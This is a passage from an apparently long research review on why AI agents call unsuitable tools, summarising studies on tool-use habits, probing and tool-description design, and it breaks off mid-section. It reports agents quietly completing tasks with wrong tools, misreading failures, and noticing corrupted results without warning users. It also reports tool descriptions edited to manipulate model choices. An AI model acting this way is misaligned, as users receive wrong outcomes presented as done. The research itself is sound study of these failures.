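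The simplest measure is how many turns the agent completed. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one tool from the working group, used the supporting tools the request needed, and took no forbidden action such as sending an email. Calls to broken tools did not count against it. The stricter accuracy score takes the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group in each stretch after a possible change, then multiplies those shares together. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two stretches scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every turn.

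Ye also measured rigidity by counting the stretches in which an agent called the same combination of groups on every turn. Xiaomi's open model MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each did this in 66% of stretches, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 50%, and GPT-5.5 in only 9%. The table shows how many turns each model completed between turns 41 and 65.

| Model | B still works (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
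|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when the working group was one that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 lost only 11 points compared with the control, while MiMo and Gemini lost about 40. GPT-5.5's accuracy score was about the same when A worked again (0.27) as in the control, where nothing had changed (0.28). Both scores are low. The model kept calling other groups alongside the working one, which wastes calls but still gets the meeting scheduled. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in six runs and completed 99% of turns when C was new.

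### Was it really a habit?

An agent can carry a tool over only if it had already settled on that tool. Ye checked this by counting the runs in which at least 80% of calls went to group B just before turn 40. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of its 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When they later missed C in those runs, DeepSeek went back to B in 100% of cases and Gemini in 93%, which is consistent with a habit formed during the session. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its trouble with C probably has another cause.

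The tools' names may also have affected the results. In a shorter version with a different harness and four runs per model, DeepSeek never missed the working group while A worked. It then missed B on 72% of turns and C on 75%, and found A again as soon as A worked. A preference for the group that worked first would explain this, as would a preference for the names in group A, such as `calendar_lookup`. Ye tested for an effect of names by swapping the groups' roles, but only with GPT-5.5, which still made the smallest share of its calls to whichever group was new.

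One DeepSeek run comes close to forced misuse. The user wanted a 75-minute meeting on Tuesday morning. The agent had used group A from the start, and it called two tools from that group, which both failed. It reasoned, "All failed. Afternoon: 1:30 PM with Room 2A. Draft." It took the afternoon time from a tool for comparing time zones, drafted an email, and finished without trying B or C. It followed the same steps on all 25 turns after the change. In a MiMo run, the agent did report a problem, but it misread the failures as meaning that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email asking for other days.

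Ye reran one path with a clearer failure message, which said the tool was temporarily unavailable, but accuracy did not improve. Over four or five runs per model, GPT-5.5's accuracy score went from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's stayed at about 0.35.

### Rivals, complements and an instruction to switch

Ye also varied how the descriptions related the groups to one another, this time in software incident response (four groups) and cloud storage (five groups). One version presented the groups as rival providers that could each do the whole job, and the other presented them as complements that each covered part of it.

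In 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs, agents called fewer groups per turn when the groups were rivals than when they were complements. GPT-5.5 went from calling all five cloud-storage groups to calling an average of 1.15. Calling all five had made sense because, according to the complementary descriptions, the agent needed them all. Narrowing helped only when the agent picked the right group. DeepSeek's accuracy score for incident response rose from 0.02 with complements to 0.26 with rivals, but Gemini narrowed its cloud-storage calls to a group that didn't work and scored 0.04.

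A short instruction made a much bigger difference to the two stronger models. It told the agent to keep using whichever tool had just worked, to switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and not to mix groups in the same turn.

| Model | Accuracy score, before and after | Turns that missed C while C worked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
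| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates how strong its habit had been, because its score was low mainly from mixing groups, which the instruction prohibited. DeepSeek's result is better evidence that an instruction can break a habit, because DeepSeek had actually been missing the working group. MiMo and Gemini barely improved, and MiMo missed C more often than before.

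At least one group of tools always worked in this test, so declining was never the right response. The instruction might do harm when no tool fits, because an agent that switches tools after every failure would try every tool on the list. The broken tools also returned failure notices, which a near-miss tool like `create_event` does not. A fourth branch after turn 40, in which no group works, would test whether agents force a tool onto an impossible task.

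### Card sorting and other habits formed in the session

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a text version of the card sorting test to six open language models from 2024, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, and didn't let them reason before answering. The rule changed every 10 to 15 cards, and the instructions said that it would. The models sorted 27% to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people, and sorted another 31% to 50% by the previous rule.

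The models did no better the longer a rule lasted, so they may never have worked out the rule they were supposed to abandon. This makes the results weaker evidence of a set effect than they appear. A model choosing at random among the three possible rules would match the old one about a third of the time, so only higher rates, such as 50% for the smaller Qwen2 model, suggest a habit.

Newer models do far better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models that could reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. When the cards were text, the best models scored within or above the range of 11 human participants. Weaker models had trouble when the cards were images. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted from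 it or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had already reported good results on the same test.

The best recent models can drop a sorting rule, yet Ye's agents kept calling broken tools. The two studies tested different models, which may partly explain the difference, but the tasks probably matter too. In card sorting, finding the rule is the whole task, and the model is told after every card whether it was right. Ye's agents had a meeting to arrange, and nobody told them that a draft email based on the wrong tool was a failure. Agents at work are usually in the same situation as Ye's.

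Earlier text can influence a model even when it contains no successful answer to repeat. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave models eight example problems about other products before a new choice. Some examples cued the models to think of products as fun and others as practical. The examples didn't show which product to choose, but changing the mix of examples shifted the models' choices.

A model's own output can have a similar effect. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for ten fitness products, one at a time, keeping its earlier ideas in the conversation. They found that early ideas narrowed the later ones, and replicated the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect weakened when they had the model write short titles first, revise them to differ more from each other, and then expand them.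 Both experiments isolate the influence of context, but neither includes a method that stops working.

### Habits from training

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest of the studies on training habits and is now mostly of historical interest. It draws on 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four and some clues suggest a false group. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street in a group of gay neighbourhoods. GPT-4 did significantly worse than the contestants, and giving it more solved puzzles as examples didn't help. The model had no practice that favoured the wrong group, so the misleading associations came from training. But the puzzles are hard, and a model could fail them without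 being fixated on anything.

Altered versions of familiar problems are a better test, because a model answering from habit should give one particular wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 medical questions of this kind for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025). In one, a patient with no brain is taking a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to a brain bleed. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. All the models date from around 2024.

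One of o1's mistakes resembles seeing a false affordance. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, it chose to recheck the pressure and wrote that special cuffs could measure it on the forehead, but no such cuffs exist. Just over half of the questions offered the option of seeking more information, the closest option to declining in any of these studies. The headline scores combine those questions with the rest.

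Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their questions measure the Einstellung effect. A model might fail a question because it lacks common sense, which is hard to rule out without an ordinary version of the same question. The study also doesn't cleanly separate the effect of training from that of the prompts, which included worked examples from a conventional exam benchmark. Those examples could have encouraged the usual way of answering, much as Luchins's practice problems did.

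Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, dealt with the first problem by writing 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the key evidence, so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. When a model diagnosed the first case correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave the same diagnosis for the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43.0% of these pairs, GPT-5 in 51.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.9%. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them sound, so flawed pairs can't explain rates this high.

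Difficulty might explain some of it. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally likely before the change, and GPT-5 got only 54.3% of the unaltered cases right. A model that guessed between the two diagnoses would keep the old one about half the time. But GPT-5 does seem to have leaned towards the old diagnosis. It kept that diagnosis in 52% of cases, switched to the correct new one in 29%, and gave some other diagnosis in 19%. It ignored the changed evidence in just over a third of its errors, and in the rest it noticed the evidence but thought too little about it or explained it away.

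Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models have stronger expectations and so are more easily trapped. But in their own figures for the Qwen3 family, the rate of being trapped fell with size, from 54.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 43.5% for the 32-billion model and 43.3% for the 235-billion model. Making the 32-billion model check the evidence for each possible diagnosis lowered its rate only to 38.3%.

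Training doesn't always tie a model to the usual use of an object. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) asked people and models to choose an unusual replacement for a typical tool, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. GPT-4o did as well as people when prompted to reason step by step, but GPT-3.5 did worse. A model with strong functional fixedness would have missed these uses. The study is less informative about whether models use a tool when none fits, because every problem included an object that would work.

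### How well do the two hypotheses hold up?

Some agents do carry tools over. DeepSeek and Gemini often went back to the group of tools they had settled on, even though those tools now returned failures. A short instruction largely stopped this in DeepSeek. But carry-over can't be the main cause of forced misuse in general. Models also failed to decline some of Liu and colleagues' tasks with a missing tool, and most of those tasks were so short that the agents had little or no earlier success to repeat. Carry-over is more likely to matter in long sessions, where an agent may have used the same tool dozens of times before it gets a task the tool can't do.

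Familiarity avoids this objection, because an agent brings its training to every session, however short. The evidence for it is less direct. *MedEinst* suggests that models favour a familiar answer after the facts have changed, but it tested diagnosis rather than tool use. Blankenstein and colleagues changed which tools a model preferred by training it, but every tool in their experiment could do the job. Familiarity is therefore a plausible cause of forced misuse, but nobody has yet isolated its effect, whereas carry-over has been shown to cause a related mistake.

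## Do agents fail to see the misfit, or see it and call the tool anyway?

An agent that calls `create_event` to move a meeting may believe the tool can move meetings, or it may have recognized that the tool can't and called it anyway. The resemblance hypothesis describes the first case, in which the tool's text creates a false affordance and the agent believes it. The payoff hypothesis describes the second. The presence hypothesis doesn't quite match either case, because an agent that calls whatever is on its list may never have considered whether the tool suits the task.

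### When only wrong tools are left

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when they don't have the right tools for a mathematics problem. They turned the steps of worked solutions into 12,369 small Python tools and matched them to 7,699 problems. A model gets the right tools alone, the right tools mixed with distractors from other problems, or distractors alone.

The distractors come in five levels of similarity to the right tools. Level 1 draws tools at random from other branches of mathematics, level 2 from the whole collection, and level 3 from the same branch as the problem. Level 4 takes the tools closest in meaning to the right ones, and level 5 prioritizes those that share the most keywords with them. The table shows how often six models called at least one tool when given five level 3 distractors.

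| Model | Called a tool: right tools only | Called a tool: right tools and distractors | Called a tool: distractors only | Solved with distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6 | 65.6% | 67.8% | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.4% | 18.9% | 17.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.4% | 86.2% | 67.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 75.6% | 69.0% | 56.3% |
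| Llama3-8B | 90.7% | 86.4% | 92.9% | 8.1% |

Claude-4.6 called tools on about two thirds of the problems when it had the right ones and on less than a sixth when it had only wrong ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. Llama3-8B called tools slightly more often when all of them were wrong. (The accuracy figures for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B must contain an error, because each is higher than the paper's figures both for problems where the model called a tool and for problems where it didn't.)

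Wrong tools could be worse than none. On problems with three dependent steps, Llama3-8B solved 30% with no tools and 14% with five distractors, which were tools written for problems in other branches of mathematics. With 50 such distractors it solved 38%, probably because a tool written for another problem can still be useful and a longer list was more likely to include one that was.

The strong models' results are better evidence that they avoid useless tools than that they decline when they lack the right one. GPT-5 solved 99.0% of the problems while calling almost no tools, so it could do the mathematics unaided. Every problem also has an answer, and a model would get no credit for replying that it lacked the right tool. Claude-4.6 can evidently leave useless tools alone when it has another way to reach the answer. The calendar agent has no other way, because it needs a tool to move a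 meeting.

Comparing call rates across the five levels could test the resemblance hypothesis, but the table gives call rates only for level 3. When the right tools stayed on the list, similarity had no consistent effect on accuracy. Choi and colleagues took the problems each model had solved with the right tools alone and checked how many it still solved after they added distractors. From level 1 to level 5, the share fell from 94% to 87% for Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 66% to 73% for Llama3-8B, and stayed at about 90% for GPT-4o-mini. Choi and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostic, not causal.

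### Changing only a tool's text

Researchers can test misperception more directly by editing a tool's text and leaving its code alone. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and edited the description of one. One edit added the claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio of edited to original tool use above 11 to 1 for both models.

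Describing a tool as actively maintained made GPT-4.1 use it about four times as often as an otherwise identical tool, even though this praise had nothing to do with what the tool could do. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 still used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, ran a more controlled experiment on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one part of a tool's text at a time (the server name, tool name, description or input format) and rotated the order of the tools. They then estimated the effect of each change with the formula

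Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here Pr(i) is the probability that the model chooses tool i. xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common or more complete version of the text and 0 otherwise, and γᵢ is the advantage of its place on the list. If two tools differ only in their text and neither has a better place, the odds of choosing the one with xᵢ = 1 are e^β to 1. The median size of β was 3.82 for the input format, or odds of about 46 to 1, and 1.48 for the server name, or about 4 to 1.

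Tool names had a clear effect in only six of 29 estimates. This seems to be limited evidence against resemblance, because the experiment compared only ordinary names for the same job and didn't test much drier ones such as `append_row`. Names may also matter more to small models. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.3% on a test of selecting several tools when the researchers renamed the tools to suit the model, and 72.2% when they rewrote the descriptions.

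The names of a tool's inputs strongly affected whether models chose it. When Li, Qiao and Gao renamed an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id`, the five models chose that tool over its twin in only 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was renamed `receiver`. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so shared words can't explain the difference. The models apparently inferred that `recipient_id` required some kind of account number, but the user had supplied an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field.

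The models were therefore judging whether a tool fitted the request, though they sometimes judged wrongly. In one comparison, only one of two email tools had a field for sending a copy to a second person. When the user asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when its main field was also called `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In nearly all their other trials, they chose the tool that had no field for a copy.

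Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing misperception causing forced misuse, because a misleading detail steered models towards a tool that lacked something the user had asked for. But a suitable tool was available, and the researchers recorded only which tool the model called. They didn't run the tools or see what the model would have told the user.

An earlier study, *MacGyver* (2023), gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 everyday problems that required using objects in unusual ways. Some of the problems had no solution, and the models had trouble recognizing these. They either offered misleading help or were far too cautious when caution was wrong. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and they wrote plans involving physical objects instead of calling software.

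### What a probe can reveal

Researchers who test whether an agent recognizes a misfit have to distinguish between knowing that a task needs a tool and knowing whether a particular tool fits. The budget meeting needs a tool, but `create_event` doesn't fit. An agent that recognizes only the need has a reason to call something, which may make it more likely to force `create_event` onto the task. Most studies of what models know about tools test only whether they recognize that a tool is needed.

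Many of them use probing, which means predicting a property from a model's internal activity. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers record h for many requests and label each request, for example as needing a tool or not. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that

σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for requests that need a tool and close to 0 for the rest, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the formula also works on new requests, the model's activity contains information about whether a tool is needed. It doesn't follow that the model uses this information.

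A probe may also be detecting only the topic of the request. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could identify from a model's activity which tool a request called for, but a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well.

They also found an apparent warning sign of wrong calls. It ranked a random wrong call above a random correct one 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a simple property of the tool lists, which involved no model, did almost as well, at 72% to 75%. Among the lists where nearly all the errors occurred, the figure for the warning sign was only 51% to 63%.

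Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Wu and colleagues shifted this activity from the pattern typical of one tool towards that of another. In eight models, this switched the call to the second tool for 56% to 78% of tool pairs, although most of these second tools didn't suit the request. The choice of tool is therefore at least partly settled before the model writes the call, and an intervention unrelated to fit can change it.

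### Knowing that a tool is needed

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models called tools when they needed them. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools. If it failed even once, the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then gave each model a calculator for the 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions, and recorded whether it called the tool.

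Depending on the model,
 models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did need, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The highest figure was for Llama 3.2 3B, which missed needed calls on 39.0% of the arithmetic problems and made unnecessary ones on 15.0%. Qwen3-8B mostly made the opposite error, with unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and missed calls on 3.5%.

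These percentages compare the model's actions with its measured ability, so on their own they don't show whether the model knew it needed a tool. To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. Both worked reasonably well, though the first was less accurate on factual questions. In the last layers, just before the model began its answer, the two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. When the researchers traced individual questions in two of the models, most errors were cases where the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed and the model did the opposite.

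Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong a word, because long sums look harder than short ones and a probe could learn to recognize them by their length. They acknowledge that their evidence about the first probe is only correlational. Still, forcing a tool call when the probe indicated need and blocking one when it didn't reduced Qwen3-8B's errors on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. The smallest improvement, for the same model on factual questions, was from 30.5% to 19.9%.

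The same remedy could make the calendar agent call a tool that doesn't fit. A probe that detects when a tool is needed would correctly indicate that moving a meeting requires one, and the system would then force a call even though the agent had only `search_events` and `create_event`. The experiment didn't test this situation because its calculator and search tool suited their tasks.

Asking the model directly was less informative than probing it. When Cheng and colleagues asked the model whether a tool was necessary before letting it answer, its replies were only weakly related to its measured need. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, asking also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator. Researchers who want to ask an agent about a tool should therefore do so in a copy of the session, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

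### Predicting a wrong call

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking whether a tool fits. They gave six open models requests with either no tools or a single plausible but wrong one.

| Model | Called a tool when the list was empty | Called a tool when the list had only a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4% | 1.1% |
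| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5% | 5.4% |

The models failed in different ways. Qwen3-4B invented a tool in more than half of the cases where it had none, but hardly ever used a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B almost never invented a tool, but used the wrong one in more than a fifth of cases. Averaging the two columns would hide this difference, and only the second column, which covers wrong-tool use, concerns near-miss tools.

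Ke and colleagues could predict these calls from the model's activity before it wrote anything. Their detector ranked a failure above a success 91% to nearly 100% of the time, and in some cases it needed only two neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up the activity. The task was made easier because they kept only requests on which a model did the same thing in all eight attempts. Random groups of the same number of neurons predicted failures about equally well, and changing the neurons that the detector relied on most had no more effect than changing others.

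The detector also doesn't show that a model recognized the misfit. It was trained only on requests for which no suitable tool existed, so it learned to predict whether the model would call a tool anyway. It could flag both an agent that mistakenly believed the tool would work and one that knew it wouldn't.

Preventing unsuitable calls may not require knowing whether the agent saw the misfit. Ke and colleagues developed separate adjustments to the model's activity that made calls more or less likely. Applying the suppressing adjustment to every request also stopped useful calls, and correct tool use in Qwen3-14B fell from 76.7% to 58.1%. So they applied an adjustment only when a detector predicted an unsuitable call or a missing one. On average across the six models, wrong calls then fell from 13.1% to 2.6% and correct tool use rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Llama 3.1 8B called the wrong tool in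 9.6% of cases, down from 22.8%.

With reasoning switched on, wrong calls became much harder to predict from the request alone. For Qwen3-4B, the average precision of the predictions (a standard score for finding rare events, where 1 is perfect) was 0.08 at the end of the request and 0.68 at the end of the reasoning. Ke and colleagues conclude that the model decides whether to make the call while it reasons. If so, its reasoning text is a natural place to look for signs that it noticed the misfit.

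### What agents say they need and what they call

Probing requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks, with two separate runs for each task. In one run, the model listed the tools it would need but could not use them. In the other, it worked on the task normally, so its list could be compared with what it did. Some tasks required tools, others, such as translating or summarizing, required none, and the rest were a mixture.

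GPT-5.5 correctly identified 68.1% of the tasks that required no tools, but it still called a tool in two thirds of those, or 45.5% of all no-tool tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning identified 44.7% and called a tool in nearly all of those. GPT-5 identified 94.2% and was less likely than GPT-5.5 to call a tool after judging correctly, but it still did so in 38.9% of tasks.

What a model says doesn't always reflect what it knows, however. In 31.9% of the tasks that needed no tools, GPT-4o made the opposite error, naming tools in one run but correctly using none in the other. Asking a model to list the tools it needs may suggest that it needs some.

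This benchmark, too, mostly tests whether models recognize when a tool is needed. In the test most relevant to fit, Li, Yue and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list. On tasks that did require tools, models often still recognized the need but chose the wrong tool or used the right one badly.

Liu and colleagues found that in tasks where a problem that should stop the agent appeared only during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign. But the agent may not have understood the warning, even though it was in its context.

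### How the three hypotheses stand

Resemblance between a tool's text and the request is the best-supported explanation, in a modified form. Changing a tool's text can have very large effects on which tool a model chooses, and one misleading field name made three recent models pass over the only tool that could do the whole job. That effect came from the kind of input the name implied, not from how many words it shared with the request. But all the text-editing experiments gave the models a working alternative, so none tested whether editing a near-miss tool's text changes how often agents decline when the right tool is missing.

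The presence hypothesis explains strong models poorly. Claude-4.6's call rate fell from 65.6% to 15.2% when only wrong tools remained, which would not have happened if being on the list were enough to get a tool called. Qwen3-4B doesn't fit the hypothesis either, since it called tools far more often with an empty list than with a wrong tool on it. Llama3-8B does fit, because its call rate barely depended on whether the tools were useful. Gemini-3.1-Pro may fit slightly, because it called tools about three times as often when the list contained distractors, although this didn't hurt its answers.

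GPT-5.5 called tools it had said it didn't need, which is similar to what the payoff hypothesis predicts. But in that study and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the alternative to calling a tool was answering without one, and both count as trying. Training that rewarded trying over declining would therefore not favor either. These results show that a model can act against its own judgment, as the hypothesis requires, but not that rewards are the cause. None of the studies both measured whether a model recognized a misfit and varied the penalty for getting it wrong.

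### Why the two mistakes need different remedies

The threshold from the first section shows why it matters which mistake an agent makes. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that `create_event` can add a lunch and 90% sure that it can move a meeting, but the tool can only add the lunch. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent makes both calls. A heavier penalty for wrong calls could raise the threshold to 0.92, which would stop the agent from trying to move the meeting but also from adding the lunch. A clearer tool description that lowered the agent's estimate for moving meetings to 5% would prevent only the wrong call.

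Now suppose the agent already puts the chance of moving the meeting at 5%, but training has left it with a threshold of zero. A clearer description might lower its estimate to 1%, but it would still make the call. Restoring the threshold to 0.6 would stop the call without affecting the lunch.

A check before the call has the same limitation. The harness could ask the agent whether the chosen tool can do what the user wants, and block the call if the agent answers no. This would catch an agent that knows the tool doesn't fit, but an agent that has misread the tool's description would answer yes. Catching that mistake requires information from another source, such as a list of what each tool can change or a look at the calendar after the call.

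## Which tool descriptions and interface designs reduce it?

Most agent developers can't retrain the model, but they can rewrite its tool descriptions, hide tools that don't fit, give it an explicit way to decline, or have a second program or model check its plans. Only a few experiments have tested these changes on tasks that no available tool could do. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related errors, and much of it omits how many correct tool calls the change also prevented.

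### Stating what a tool cannot do

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic proposed for connecting agents to outside software. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Three language models rated each tool's description from 1 to 5 on its purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, explanation of inputs, length and examples. An average score below 3 on any of these counted as a defect.

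By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. That figure overstates the problem, because a description without examples counts as defective. But 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly, and many did not state its limitations. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) also reports that repeated tool names affected about 73% of the MCP servers it studied.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, spelling out what an experienced one would take for granted. An experienced colleague knows that adding a meeting to a calendar doesn't remove the old one. The original description of `create_event` might say only "Creates a calendar event with a title, date and time." A fuller version could look like this:

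| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Adds one new event to the calendar, with a title, a date and a time. |
| Limits | Cannot move, edit or delete an existing event. If the meeting is already on the calendar, this tool leaves two entries. |
| When not to use it | Do not use this tool alone to reschedule a meeting. If no other tool can change or remove the old entry, tell the user before creating anything. |
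| Examples | Suitable: "Add lunch with Priya on Friday at 12:30." Unsuitable: "Move Thursday's budget meeting to 4 pm." |

Without the word "alone", an agent that also has `delete_event` might refuse a request it could carry out. The limits correct a false belief about the tool, and the last sentence of the third part permits the agent to decline. An experiment that added the whole text at once couldn't separate these two effects.

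Hasan and colleagues tested fuller tool descriptions on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 realistic tasks in areas such as finance and web search. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the descriptions, and four other models used them. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but it fell in about one in six comparisons, and the agents took a median of 67% more steps. For three of the models, the researchers compared their new runs with the benchmark's original published results. The new runs also used a different search service, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

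Leaving out the examples did no measurable harm, so a developer who is short of space could probably drop them first. However, Hasan and colleagues define examples as demonstrations of correct use and didn't separately test examples of unsuitable requests. The benchmark also rewards completing tasks, not declining impossible ones. The extra steps could therefore help or harm an agent without the right tool, since it might use them to check its work or to try every other tool on the list.

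Their method for discovering a tool's limitations would also miss the limitation that matters for `create_event`, which is that using it on an existing meeting creates a second one. They ran each tool on some tasks that should succeed and at least one that should produce an error or an empty result. This worked well for a stock price tool, which needed a longer period and returned nothing for a single day. But `create_event` would report success, so a tester would have to check the calendar afterwards to notice the duplicate.

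Input names can also mislead a model. Anthropic recommends calling an input `user_id` instead of `user` so that the model knows what to supply, which is good advice if the tool needs an ID. In the experiment by Li, Qiao and Gao, models avoided a suitable email tool because its input was named `recipient_id` and the user had supplied an email address.

Even an accurate description may not help an agent that recognizes the misfit and makes the call anyway, so a developer could also change what the tool returns. For example, `create_event` could return a confirmation and a note that another budget meeting is on the calendar for the same day at 2 pm. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice that tools should return information relevant to the agent's next action. If the agent acts on the note, it could delete the duplicate or tell the user about the old meeting.

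### Do agents act on warnings?

Warning labels on tool results may help only a little. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, researchers replaced correct answers in search results with plausible wrong ones, labelled the results by reliability, and instructed six models to take the labels into account. Without labels, the models gave the wrong answer in 75.4% of the runs where it appeared, compared with 70.3% when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High".

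Comparing "Low" with "High" is fairer than comparing either with no label, because both came with the same instruction. All six models adopted fewer wrong answers with "Low" than with "High", but by only 4.6 percentage points on average. GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 81.4% without a label and 74.6% even with "High", so the instruction, or having a label at all, seems to have made that model more careful. Which source was named made little difference, with an average rate of 72.2% for results labelled Reuters and 72.0% for those labelled Reddit.

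These labels concerned whether a result was true, not whether a tool suited the task. A message about a second budget meeting might work better than a general warning about reliability, but the study didn't test messages like that.

Agents can also notice a problem without telling the user. The same study corrupted the output of a tool that runs code. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted the wrong result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of final answers that used corrupted results included a warning to the user.

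The researchers then tried three instructions. One told the model to compare results with what it already knew, another to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and the third to disclose conflicts to the user.

| Instruction | Adopted a wrong search result | Accuracy with correct search results | Adopted a wrong code result | Accuracy with correct code results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
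| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

Comparing reduced the adoption of wrong search results most, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. This resembles over-refusal, because the models relied less on good information too. Verifying barely lowered accuracy, although it requires more calls.

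An instruction to check conflicting results might never apply to a calendar agent, because a message that `create_event` has succeeded doesn't conflict with anything the agent knows. The developer could instead tell the agent to call `search_events` after every change and compare the calendar with what the user asked for. A search for Thursday would return both meetings.

For code, six models adopted wrong results in 40.2% of cases when the results came from a tool they had called, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in whether the models had a tool available, so the source of the output may not fully explain the gap. For search, the rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%.

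### Hiding tools that do not help

An agent can't call `create_event` if the harness doesn't offer it. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer used the facts that each tool needs and produces to decide which tools to show at each step. In their dentist appointment example, the agent starts with the date, a description of the event and the new time, and the goal is the fact "event updated". Simplified entries for three of the tools might look like this:

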